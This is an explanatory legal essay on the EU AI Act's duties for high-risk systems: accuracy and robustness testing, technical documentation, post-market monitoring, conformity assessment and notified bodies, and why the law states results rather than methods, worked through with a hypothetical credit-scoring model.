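Accuracy has a broader meaning in the Act than in machine learning, where it usually means the share of correct predictions. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commission's request for harmonised standards, which describes accuracy as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy.

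Article 15(1) requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision clarifying what level of accuracy is appropriate. They argue that choosing that level involves value judgements as well as technical ones.

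Robustness is how well the system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 15(4) uses stricter language for it, requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible". To test this, the firm might delete the income field from some test applications, enter monthly income in place of annual income in others, and measure how much the results deteriorate. It could also design the system to withhold a score when too much information is missing. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" would require every available improvement, regardless of cost. That seems too strict, since Article 15(1) requires only an appropriate level of robustness, but the Act doesn't specify how much resilience is enough.

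Systems that continue to learn after sale must also keep biased outputs from distorting their future inputs, as far as possible. If a credit model wrongly rejects most self-employed applicants, the bank will collect few records of self-employed people repaying, and a model that learns from those records may repeat the mistake.

The cybersecurity duty covers deliberate interference by unauthorised third parties. Article 15(5) mentions attacks that corrupt the training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality. For example, a fraudster might discover that splitting one large debt into several small ones raises a credit score. The provider chooses the defences, which must be appropriate to the risks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) draws on machine learning research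 to examine why the robustness and cybersecurity duties are difficult to implement, and aims to bring legal terms closer to technical ones.

A system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. The EU wrote this existing rule into the AI Act in 2026 to make it more visible.

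### Recording and declaring the results

According to the European Commission page, Annex IV requires the provider to record its validation and testing procedures, the main characteristics of the data, the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and the test logs. The people responsible must date and sign all test reports. The provider must also state the expected accuracy overall and for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used.

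Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its metrics are appropriate, but does not expressly require the same for its thresholds. The firm should still justify them, because Article 9(8) requires thresholds to be appropriate and the documentation as a whole must demonstrate compliance. For example, the file should explain both why the firm measured the share of defaulters caught and why 60% was enough.

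Providers can consult the *Technical documentation guideline* from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, on what the file should contain and how to retain it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist of questions. They found that a provider can struggle to gather the necessary evidence when its system includes another company's general-purpose model. The scoring firm could face this problem if it used such a model to read applicants' bank statements. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the supplier covering the necessary information and technical access, so the firm should decide what it needs before building the model into its product.

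Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Recital 74 urges providers to communicate them clearly and without misleading statements. "95% accurate" would be a poor declaration if the model reached that figure by approving every applicant. The declaration goes to the bank, and Article 15 gives applicants no right to see it.

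### Monitoring after sale

A credit model can deteriorate without anyone changing it, for instance when rising interest rates make previously affordable loans hard to repay. Article 72 therefore requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements (European Commission, *Article 72*). The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and the risks, and the provider must set it out in a plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

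The Act does not specify how often to check or how much deterioration should trigger action. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for credit scoring. The template was going to be binding, but the European Union made it voluntary in 2026 to give providers more flexibility.

Financial institutions that provide their own credit models may build the monitoring into systems they already run under financial services law. The scoring firm can do this only if it is also a financial institution. It also depends on the bank for repayment data, so its sales contract should require the bank to supply it.

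| Duty | What the Act fixes | What the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, Article 9(1)–(5) | Risks to cover; preference for reducing them through design | Scale for rating risks; level of remaining risk it considers acceptable |
| Testing, Article 9(6)–(8) | Tests before sale; metrics and thresholds defined in advance | Metrics, pass marks and allowance for chance |
| Data and bias, Articles 10 and 4a | Quality criteria; examination for bias; conditions for using sensitive data | Sample size, groups compared and tolerable differences |
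| Accuracy, Article 15(1) and (3) | "Appropriate" and consistent level; declaration to deployers | Measure and level |
| Robustness and cybersecurity, Article 15(4)–(5) | Resilience to faults and attacks | Faults and attacks simulated; defences |
| Test records, Annex IV | Minimum contents; signed and dated reports | Evidence and arguments used to justify the results |
| Monitoring, Article 72 | Continuous evaluation under a documented plan | Frequency of checks; level of deterioration that triggers action |

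### What limits the provider's choice

These figures have to suit the system's intended purpose, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The definition covers uses described in the instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. If the firm tests its model only on small consumer loans but recommends it for mortgages in a brochure, it will need evidence for mortgages too.

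Article 8 also requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting the requirements. A firm would find it hard to defend a new model that performed clearly worse than the simple scoring formulas lenders already use. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes a general rule that a system must be at least as accurate as the average human doing the same task, or as a commonly used non-AI system if that is better than humans. The comparison would also include established AI systems, but not exceptional ones.

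The proposal would give authorities something to measure against, but it is not law. It also needs a shared measure of accuracy, which is hard to get in lending. Comparing a model with loan officers on past loans leaves out everyone the officers rejected, so the comparison doesn't count the good borrowers they wrongly turned away. Schnurr accepts that some tasks have no agreed measure and would assess those systems case by case, on whether they are accurate enough to avoid causing risks to their users.

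The firm must also consider foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. White & Case complain that the definition does not explain whose intention counts. The definition of intended purpose seems to answer this, since it refers to the use intended "by the provider". It is harder to decide which misuse is foreseeable. A bank might well use a consumer-loan score to set credit limits for small businesses, so the firm should evaluate that risk. The firm would have less reason to expect a landlord to obtain the scores and use them to choose tenants.

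A good average can also hide poor results for particular groups. Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Few minors apply for loans, but the firm might check its results for applicants with disabilities or very low incomes. If only 50 of the 500 defaulters in its test were under 25, its estimate of the share of young defaulters the model catches would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The firm could collect more data or disclose the uncertainty, but it should not present the figure as reliable.

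### Testing on real applicants

Past records do not show how loan officers will react to a score. Article 9(7) therefore allows, but does not require, testing in real-world conditions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* page, a test that meets the legal conditions does not count as putting the system on the market.

The firm must get its test plan approved by the market surveillance authority in the country where it will run the test. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law doesn't provide for tacit approval. The firm must also register the test, which may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Article 60, which AGORA reproduces, also requires that applicants normally give informed consent and that the system's output can be reversed or disregarded.

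The time limit makes this option less useful for credit scoring. If the model predicts whether someone will miss three payments within a year, a six-month test ends before any borrower has completed that year. Even with the extension, only loans granted at the start of the test would have run for the full year. The test could show whether loan officers understand the scores or rely on them too much, but the firm would still need data from older loans to measure how well the model predicts default.

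Article 60 originally covered only the uses listed in Annex III. In 2026 the European Union extended it to products under Section A of Annex I and added Article 60a for products under Section B, such as aircraft. Member states that choose to allow tests under Article 60a must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before implementing it, and require a testing plan agreed with the relevant authority. The framework must include most of the safeguards in Article 60, but it need not require that the output be reversible, presumably because nobody can undo a steering or braking command once a vehicle has carried it out. The postponement of the high-risk duties does not cover either article.

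### Benchmarks for accuracy and robustness

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies. A benchmark is a shared test for comparing systems, such as a common set of anonymised loans with an agreed way of scoring the predictions. The Commission must work with relevant organisations, including measurement (metrology) bodies, but does not have to create a benchmark itself. Recital 74 mentions this task alongside EU laws that aim to ensure weighing and measuring instruments are accurate.

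The comparison with weighing is limited. An inspector can check a shop's scales with a one-kilogram weight, but a lender has no equivalent reference for an applicant's true probability of default, because it can observe only whether the applicant repays.

In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing benchmarks under Article 15(2) or what form they would take. Such benchmarks could make results easier to compare, but Article 15(2) concerns how to measure accuracy and robustness, not what levels are required. A common test might show that one model catches 62% of defaulters and another 66% without establishing whether either is good enough to sell.

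### The credit model's test file

Suppose the firm intends its model for consumer loans of up to €20,000 in Germany, with a recommended cut-off score of 500. Its file describes the 10,000 loans in the test, all granted in late 2024, and explains how the firm kept them separate from the loans it used for training and tuning. It identifies the main gap in the data, which is the missing repayment history of rejected applicants. It then sets out the pass marks, with a date showing that the firm chose them before the test, and the results:

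| Measure | Pass mark set by the firm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of one defaulter and one repaying borrower in which the defaulter has the worse score | At least 80% | 83% |
| Defaulters who score below 500 | At least 60% | 62% |
| Repaying borrowers who score below 500 | At most 15% | 14% |
| Difference between women and men on the previous measure | At most 3 percentage points | 2.4 points |
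| Fall in the share of defaulters caught when income data are missing | At most 5 percentage points | 3 points |

The model's measured figures meet every pass mark. But the model would have refused 1,330 of the 9,500 borrowers who repaid (14%), compared with the 310 defaulters it caught. About four out of five people it would have refused therefore repaid their loans. The firm might argue that a default costs a bank far more than a good loan earns, and an authority might reply that the firm has counted the bank's losses and ignored the applicants'.

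The Act doesn't set the pass marks, the number of loans to test, the margin of error to allow, or the cut-off of 500. If the bank raises the cut-off to 550, it will catch more defaulters but turn away more reliable borrowers, and the declared results will no longer apply to its use of the model. The firm should therefore report results for several cut-offs and state the range for which it has validated the model.

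The monitoring plan needs figures too. The firm might run a monthly check on the mix of applicants and a quarterly check on the share of defaulters the model caught, and investigate if that share falls below 58%. The model predicts default within a year, so the quarterly check can only cover loans at least a year old. The bank may therefore spend a year using a model that no longer works to refuse people before the check reveals the problem.

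## How conformity is assessed and by whom

The scoring firm has a test file in which its model meets every pass mark. Before selling the model, the firm must complete a conformity assessment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* page defines as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. For credit scoring, the firm does this assessment itself.

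### Which procedure applies

Article 43 makes the procedure depend on why the system is high-risk:

| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as credit scoring and recruitment | Internal control (Annex VI) | Provider |
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), harmonised standards or common specifications applied in full | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Provider or notified body |
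| Biometrics, all other cases | Annex VII | Notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys | Procedure in the product law, with additions from the AI Act | Notified body, unless the product law allows self-assessment |
| Products under Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft and machinery | Procedure in the product law | Depends on the product law |

The scoring firm cannot choose its assessment procedure. It could pay an outside auditor to examine the model, but it would still have to complete its own assessment.

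The biometric systems covered here identify people at a distance, sort them by biometric characteristics or infer their emotions. According to the European Commission, their providers need a notified body if they have applied only part of a harmonised standard, if they have not applied common specifications that exist in place of a standard, or if neither exists. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses only the restricted part. The standards on the Section 2 requirements are still in development, so a biometric provider could not choose internal control today.

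A provider can normally choose any notified body. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Some systems, such as a toy that infers a child's emotions, fit two rows of the table. In 2026 the European Union gave priority to the product procedure in such cases, so the toy's maker follows the procedure in toy law.

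It also made the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, responsible for third-party assessments of certain systems under its supervision. These include a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, and the provider pays.

### Internal control under Annex VI

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* contains three checks, all of which the provider makes:

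1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This system is the set of written policies and procedures by which the company designs, tests and monitors its AI.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Section 2.
3. It verifies that the design and development process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with the documentation.

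For the second check, the scoring firm rereads its own test file against Articles 8 to 15. In the third, it might find that it promised in the file to check the share of defaulters caught every quarter, but never arranged to get repayment data from the bank.

Annex VI does not require the firm to repeat any test or to assign the checks to people who did not build the model. Developers who accidentally tested the model on loans they had also used to train it may overlook the mistake again when they carry out the checks.

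### Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII

Suppose a company sells software that recognises banned football supporters by their faces as they enter a stadium. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the company applies to a notified body, submits its technical and quality management documentation, and declares that it has not filed the same application with another body. The declaration should stop companies from applying to several bodies and choosing the most lenient.

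The notified body first decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation, with powers that become more intrusive as doubts remain:

- **Data.** Where relevant and necessary for its task, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
- **Tests.** It may demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
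- **Model.** It may examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it makes a reasoned request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets continue to apply.

In the stadium example, the notified body might notice that few of the test photographs show people with dark skin. It could ask the company to test the system on more such photographs, and run its own test if the new results looked doubtful. It would need access to the model only if these steps were not enough to assess conformity.

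If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate. Under Article 44, the certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and can be renewed. If the system does not comply, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the refusal, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically and may test the AI system again during an audit. According to the German standards and testing organisation VDE, the forthcoming standard prEN 18285 will help notified bodies apply Annex VII consistently by setting out assessment phases and the types of evidence for each requirement.

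### Declaration, CE marking and registration

After a successful assessment, Article 47 requires the provider to sign an EU declaration of conformity and keep it available to authorities for ten years. By signing, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance, even if a notified body has certified it.

The provider then adds the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets the EU rules that require the marking. Software can carry it digitally. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the letters "CE". A credit model sold to a bank will have no such number, because nobody outside the provider had to assess it.

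The marking also gives the provider limited legal protection. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues warn in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that it does not protect the provider from product liability.

Under Article 49, the provider of an Annex III system must also register itself and the system in an EU database before sale. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. The entry for a credit model is public and includes the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A rejected applicant could therefore look up the model's declared accuracy, although that information is meant only for deployers under Article 15.

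The law firm Cooley reports that the Commission wanted the Omnibus to abolish registration for providers who claim the exemption in Article 6(3), but that Parliament and the Council kept registration in a simplified form.

### Assessment after a substantial modification

A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer will use the modified system. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with Section 2 or alters the system's intended purpose.

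The scoring firm can reduce the number of new assessments by planning changes to its model in advance. Its original file might state that it will refit the model every six months on the latest loans, with the same inputs and pass marks. A refit within those limits should not count as a substantial modification. Adding data from applicants' social media accounts probably would, because the firm has not shown that these data are relevant or free of harmful bias. For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and documented.

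Under Annex VII, the provider must report relevant changes to the notified body, which decides whether they require a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides this itself. The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification, according to a document on IPEX, a platform where parliaments in the EU exchange information.

### Choice of method and burden of proof

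A provider can meet the requirements by any method that works, but its choice affects how much it has to prove.

A high-risk AI system that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to conform to the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. If a standard explained how to measure accuracy but not how to look for bias, the provider would still have to demonstrate compliance on bias.

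The European Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a question-and-answer page on the standards, explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must disprove conformity. An authority could do so, for example, by showing that a model built to the standard fails badly on real applicants.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission may adopt them only if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards organisations have refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a standard that does not follow the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also not already cite a suitable standard, and the Commission must not expect to cite one there within a reasonable period. Once it cites a standard,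 it must repeal the specifications that cover the same requirements.

A provider can reject common specifications, but it must "duly justify" that its own solution meets the requirements at least as well. Article 40 places no such duty on providers who depart from a harmonised standard. Common specifications therefore constrain providers more than harmonised standards do.

If the provider has not applied any harmonised standards, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet the requirements, including any other standards or technical specifications it used. This currently applies to the scoring firm.

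| Provider's choice | What the provider must show | Who has to prove the disputed point |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a cited harmonised standard | That it followed the standard | Authority must disprove conformity |
| Follows common specifications | That it followed the specifications | Authority must disprove conformity |
| Departs from common specifications | That its solution is at least equivalent | Provider |
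| Uses its own methods where no common specifications exist | That its solutions meet the requirements | Provider, if an authority makes a reasoned request |

The last two rows may be less straightforward when an authority wants to fine a provider, because it would probably have to prove the breach itself, as authorities imposing penalties usually must. This would not help the scoring firm much if its file were poor, because Article 16 separately requires providers to demonstrate conformity on request, and failing to do so can also lead to a fine.

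Following a standard changes only the burden of proof for a credit model, but for a biometric system it also determines whether the provider can avoid assessment by a notified body. A biometric company may use its own method instead, but it then has to pay for that outside assessment.

### What changed for products in 2026

Under the original Article 43(3), manufacturers of products in Section A of Annex I followed their sector's procedure, plus Annex VII's rules on access to data, tests and the model. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German Accreditation Body, compared the sector procedures and found that many did not cover the manufacturer's quality management system. In one common combination, a notified body approves a specimen of the product and the manufacturer ensures that later units match it. The researchers argue that inspecting a specimen is inconclusive for AI that keeps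 learning or behaves unpredictably, because much depends on how the manufacturer responds when the system changes.

The Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal would have added an assessment of the quality management system but removed the additional rules on data, tests and the model. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that an assessor could then sometimes have approved a company's organisation without testing its AI. The final text requires an assessment of the quality management system, includes periodic audits and keeps the rules on data, tests and the model.

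Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. The revised Article 43(3) preserves this option, but only for manufacturers who also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering every requirement in Section 2. A toy maker whose toy has a high-risk AI component will therefore need a notified body until such standards or specifications exist.

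The Omnibus also left a gap for custom-made medical devices. Most of them do not need third-party assessment, even if medical device law treats them as risky. Jacobs and colleagues show that AI safety components in the exempt devices therefore do not qualify as high-risk through the product route, so they avoid the AI Act's requirements as well as the assessment. They call this a failure of legislative design.

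The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Section 2 of the AI Act and the Act's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting. Until that regulation has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use those written for the AI Act to obtain a presumption of conformity. Outside assessment also remains, since the Machinery Regulation already requires it for safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning.

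More products may follow. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on simplifying the rules for medical devices would also amend the list in Annex I.

### Who can act as a notified body

Notified bodies already assess lifts, toys and medical devices under the product laws. The revised Article 43(3) lets them assess the AI in these products before they are designated under the AI Act, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against parts of Article 31. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028.

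It is unclear how long the interim power lasts. According to a recital, it lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the duties for these products begin on 2 August 2028. Article 43(3) sets only a deadline for applying for designation, so a notified body that applied in time could arguably continue while the authority considers its application. Under the recital's reading, late designations would leave manufacturers without an assessor.

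To speed up designation, a body seeking approval under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application if the product law provides for one. The new Annex XIV introduces codes that specify what each notified body may assess. A body that assesses AI for reading X-rays would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for systems that process images. Biometrics, generative AI and emerging technologies such as agentic AI have separate codes. Credit scoring has no code of its own because no notified body assesses it.

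Smaller companies can submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission must produce the form, but the Omnibus sets no deadline for it. Small mid-caps can also use the form. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are companies that have fewer than 750 employees and meet a limit on turnover or assets. The form must still cover everything in Annex IV, so it reduces a company's paperwork without reducing the testing it has to do.

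It is unclear how many notified bodies and national authorities member states have designated so far. Each state must have at least one notifying authority, which designates notified bodies, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems after sale. Most states were behind schedule a week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU*. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still described its tracker of national authorities as a work in progress.

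These delays also hold up notified bodies, which cannot obtain a designation until the responsible authority is in place. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some states are late in appointing the authorities responsible for bodies that test AI medical devices.

### The dispute over self-assessment

Internal control allows providers to assess their own systems. The scoring firm set the thresholds for passing, ran the tests, wrote the file and then judged whether the file was good enough. It also loses sales if it decides the file is inadequate. A notified body might have asked why a model that refuses about four reliable borrowers for every defaulter it catches is accurate enough, but no outsider has to see the file before sale.

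Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control requires only a one-time check of the quality management system, whereas Annex VII provides for continuing audits. The scoring firm must still monitor its model under Article 72, but no notified body checks whether it does.

One argument for internal control is that authorities can still supervise systems after sale. The Council of the European Union's text of the Act gives market surveillance authorities the full enforcement powers of EU product law. For systems that banks provide or use, the authority is normally the financial supervisor, which already inspects banks and understands lending. It can demand the technical file, and the signed declaration shows who is responsible. A false or careless assessment could expose the firm to a fine.

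Requiring a notified body for every Annex III system could also leave providers waiting a long time for an assessor. Annex III covers software for lenders, employers, schools and public agencies, and many of these systems will need reassessment when they change.

The argument about scarce assessors is convincing for the first years, but supervision after sale is weaker than an outside check before it. An authority can correct a problem only after noticing it, and by then the model may have led to thousands of refusals. Staff shortages would affect supervision too, and states that were slow to name authorities will have to equip them to examine complex models.

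Notified bodies would not remove every conflict of interest, since providers usually choose and pay them. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. A notified body would also have no legal pass mark for credit models. It could discover that the firm had tested on its training data, but it would still have to decide whether catching 62% of defaulters was enough. Outside assessment would therefore do more to prevent careless or dishonest testing than to settle what "appropriate" means.

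The Commission can extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to credit scoring and other Annex III uses through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. Article 43(6) requires it to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. There is no record yet of how well internal control prevents harm, because that procedure is not yet compulsory.

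## Why the law states results and leaves methods open

In 1985, long before it considered a law on AI, the European Union began regulating products by stating the results they must achieve. For about fifteen years before that, it had tried to write technical details into law, and governments had struggled to agree on them.

### From detailed directives to the New Approach

In the 1980s, a company selling lifts across Europe had to meet different technical rules in each country. According to the European Commission's *A New Community Standards Policy* (1990), one lift manufacturer put the cost of these differences at 8 to 10% of its total production costs.

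The first remedy was to replace the national rules with equally detailed European ones, which required governments' unanimous agreement until 1986. In *The New Approach to the New Approach*, Schepel (2013) recalls a directive on lawnmower noise that took six years to adopt and another on rollover protection for narrow tractors that ran to 43 pages. The European Commission acknowledged that the technology had sometimes changed by the time governments agreed. In *Completing the Internal Market* (June 1985), the Commission urged governments not to let the unanimity requirement obstruct progress.

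The Court of Justice had already suggested a solution in 1979, when its Cassis de Dijon judgment rejected German rules that kept a French liqueur off the market because it contained too little alcohol. The European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) explains that, following the judgment, European law did not need to harmonise anything beyond essential requirements if a country could exclude another member state's products only for failing those requirements.

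The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved the "New Approach" in a resolution of 7 May 1985 (Council, 1985). Legislators would set only the essential requirements. Standards organisations would write voluntary technical specifications, and authorities would presume that products made to those specifications met the requirements. The Council wanted each law to cover a wide range of products so that it would no longer have to produce a separate technical directive for each product.

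Laws on pressure vessels, toys and machinery followed between 1987 and 1989. The European Commission counts about 27 New Approach directives and about 700 traditional ones for industrial products, but each New Approach directive could cover an entire sector.

The EU later filled in what the resolution had left vague. Decision 768/2008 set out a common framework for product laws, including a menu of assessment procedures that range from a manufacturer's internal checks to full outside inspection. It is part of the New Legislative Framework, on which the AI Act is based. Regulation 1025/2012 governs how the Commission requests harmonised standards and how the Commission and member states can object to them. Before that regulation, according to Schepel, the Commission had long denied responsibility for deciding whether a standard met the essential requirements.

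### What an essential requirement should contain

Under the European Commission's guide, essential requirements state what a product has to achieve or which hazard its maker has to address, but "do not specify the technical solutions for doing so". A duty to make a credit score interpretable for the bank therefore qualifies as an essential requirement, but a duty to explain the score with SHAP, a common post-hoc method, would not.

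Under the guide, essential requirements must also be worded precisely enough to create obligations that authorities can enforce, and to let authorities assess a product against them even if no harmonised standard exists.

### If the 2021 proposal had named a method

Suppose the Commission's April 2021 proposal had required providers to explain every output with SHAP. SHAP compares a model's output for one case with its average output and divides the difference among the inputs. If applicants score 520 on average and one scores 430, SHAP might attribute −60 points to her missed payments, −50 to her debts and +20 to her income.

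To calculate these shares exactly, a computer has to evaluate each input with every possible selection of the others. Twenty inputs allow about a million selections, which is manageable, but a photograph with a million pixels allows far too many. Engineers therefore estimate the shares or group the pixels into regions. If they group the pixels, the explanation depends partly on how they drew the regions.

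| System | What SHAP would produce | What people need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Credit model with 20 inputs | 20 numbers | What lowered the applicant's score |
| Software that flags possible tumours on scans | A number for each pixel or region | Which area looks abnormal, and how often such warnings are wrong |
| Software that grades essays | A number for each word | Which marking criteria the essay did not meet |
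| Language model that summarises a 2,000-word case file in 300 words | Up to 600,000 numbers, one for each pairing of a word in the file with a word in the summary | Whether the file supports each statement in the summary |

The rule would have suited credit scoring fairly well. For scans, lawmakers would have needed further rules on how to group pixels. The language model's provider would have had to produce a mass of numbers that hardly anyone could use. Under Article 13, the provider can instead link each statement in the summary to the supporting passage in the file, if that enables the deployer to interpret the output.

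If the proposal had prescribed methods, they would have predated ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months later, in November 2022. By December 2027, when the duties for credit scoring begin, the methods would have been more than six and a half years old, a longer delay than with the lawnmower directive.

Lawmakers could have named SHAP only for models that work on tables of figures, but they would then have needed another rule for images and another for text, and would have been writing technical law product by product again. They could also have put the method in an annex for the Commission to update. The 2021 proposal did something similar with its definition of AI, which relied on an annex of techniques. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) complained that this definition covered many software applications that raised no major concerns. The final Act replaced the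 list with a general definition.

Open wording also allows legal requirements to become stricter over time without an amendment. The European Commission notes that under such laws, a product is judged against the state of technical know-how when it goes on the market. If engineers establish a much better way of explaining credit scores by 2030, an authority can expect the provider of a new model sold that year to take account of it. If the law named SHAP as the required method, the provider could use SHAP without considering the better one.

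These are good reasons for not naming a method, but they do not justify every open phrase in the Act. Parliament's stricter 2023 wording, with its state-of-the-art test, did not name a technique either, so it would have worked just as well for language models. Lawmakers can require a more exact or ambitious result and still let engineers decide how to achieve it.

### Expertise, box-ticking and better solutions

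Another argument is that engineers know more than legislators about how to build and test these systems. If the Act had required every high-risk system to be right at least 90% of the time, an engineer would quickly have noticed that a credit model could pass by approving everybody when defaults are rare. The joint technical committee that drafts the AI standards brings together experts from industry, society and academia, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

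Technical expertise is less useful for deciding how many reliable borrowers a bank may refuse for each defaulter it avoids. An engineer can calculate that a higher cut-off will catch 50 more defaulters and turn away 300 more people who would have repaid, but can't calculate whether that trade-off is fair. The argument therefore supports letting experts choose the measure more strongly than letting them choose the pass mark.

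If the law named a method, it would also be easier to comply in form only. The scoring firm could attach 20 SHAP values to each score and satisfy that requirement even if every loan officer misread them. Under Article 14, an authority can ask whether the officers can interpret the score correctly, and the firm can't show this just by producing the SHAP values.

This advantage depends on somebody checking the result, and no outsider has to check a credit-scoring system before it is sold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also expect the harmonised standard on accuracy to focus on procedure and leave the difficult choices to providers. A firm could follow the whole standard and still sell a model that refuses credit to too many people, so the open approach also risks box-ticking.

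The freedom to depart from a standard matters most when a firm has found a better method. Suppose the scoring firm replaces its neural network with a scorecard, a table that adds or subtracts fixed points for each answer on the application form. The bank can read the reasons for a score from the table, but if the law required SHAP, the firm would still have to run a separate calculation to explain it.

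Under the New Approach of 1985, the Council allowed manufacturers to use their own criteria, "for example in cases of innovation", if an independent body attested that the product met the essential requirements. The AI Act keeps a version of this condition for biometric systems but drops it for credit scoring, where a firm can use its own methods and still assess itself.

Companies may find it hard to use their own methods in practice. Schepel argues that proving conformity without the standards is so expensive and complicated that they are voluntary mainly in theory. The evidence is a 2012 judgment about Fra.bo, an Italian maker of copper pipe fittings. A private German standards body began requiring fittings to survive 3,000 hours in boiling water, and cancelled Fra.bo's certificate when the company did not provide satisfactory test results. German law allowed other ways of proving quality,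 but the Court of Justice found them too difficult and costly to be a real alternative. Almost all German customers bought certified fittings, so the body in effect controlled access to the market.

A credit-scoring firm could face similar pressure once the AI standards exist. A bank's purchasing department may insist on a model that follows the standards because it can't easily judge a firm's own method. The firm would still have the legal right to use its own method, but it might lose the bank as a customer.

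Standards are also supposed to be easier to revise than laws. If a harmonised standard recommended SHAP and researchers then found a serious flaw in the method, CEN and CENELEC could revise the standard without a vote in Parliament. The Commission could also withdraw the standard's legal effect in the meantime.

The AI Act's history gives this argument little support so far. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later. The Commission requested harmonised standards for the Act from CEN and CENELEC in 2023, and by October 2026 they had published one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because postponing a deadline is easier than agreeing on how to test a model. Revising an existing standard should also take less time than writing the first one.

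### How the Commission and industry defend flexibility

In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission says that the Act sets "result-oriented requirements and obligations" and leaves the technical solutions to "industry-driven standards and codes of practice" (quoted in Ojanen, 2025, *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*). The Commission argues that standards can be adapted to different uses and leave room for new technical solutions. Its *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already described AI as a "family of computer programming techniques", which makes a single prescribed method hard to defend.

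The European Commission adds that harmonised standards give companies legal certainty and help them win customers' trust. It reviews each standard against the Act before giving it legal effect, so drafters cannot simply substitute their own requirements. But until the standards exist, a provider has only the Act's open wording, which gives it flexibility and little certainty.

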